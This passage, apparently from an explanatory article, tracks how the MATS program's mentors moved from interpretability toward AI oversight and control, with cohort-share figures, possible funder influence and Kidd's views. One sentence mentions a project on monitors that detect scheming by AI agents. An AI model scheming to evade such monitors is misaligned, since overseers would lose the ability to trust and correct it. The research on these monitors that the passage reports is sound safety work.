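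The supply of mentors in other subjects had grown too, with 11 in oversight and control that winter. Some mentors in these subjects had come from interpretability. Hobbhahn, who had once published on mechanistic interpretability, supervised a summer 2025 project on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking at their internals. Nanda's stream also fell from 16% of the cohort in winter 2023–24 to 8% in summer 2025. About 6 percentage points of that drop came from the program's growth, since ten fellows would have been only 10% of the larger cohort. The other 2 came from Nanda taking eight fellows instead of ten.

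Funders may have encouraged the shift, but the evidence is indirect. When readers asked who had advised MATS on its mentors, MATS compared the process to academic peer review and said the integrity of the process depended on the MATS team and its "primary funders". Some of the advisors also worked at grantmaking organisations. These links gave funders a way to influence the choice of mentors, but they don't show that any funder wanted less interpretability.

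Kidd also told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the money and people in AI safety support a strategy of keeping AI systems under control while using them to speed up alignment research. That would make it easier to find mentors and jobs in AI control, even if donors never told training programs what to teach.

The first cuts probably had less to do with disappointment in interpretability research than with its large share of the program. MATS announced its plan in 2024, more than a year before Nanda's team publicly changed course. Its stated reason was that one subject had too large a share, not that the research had failed. Interpretability's share hit its lowest known point in summer 2025, before the pragmatic turn, and was higher just afterward, according to Kidd's figures. Doubts about the research could still have affected the advisors' ratings earlier, but MATS hasn't published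 those ratings.

Kidd saw plenty of room for attempts to understand models completely. He reasoned that AI systems might soon do research much faster than people, so a plan that would otherwise take decades could succeed sooner if people had laid the groundwork. He described the interpretability research at Timaeus and Simplex as promising long shots, and MATS continued to support mentors from both groups.
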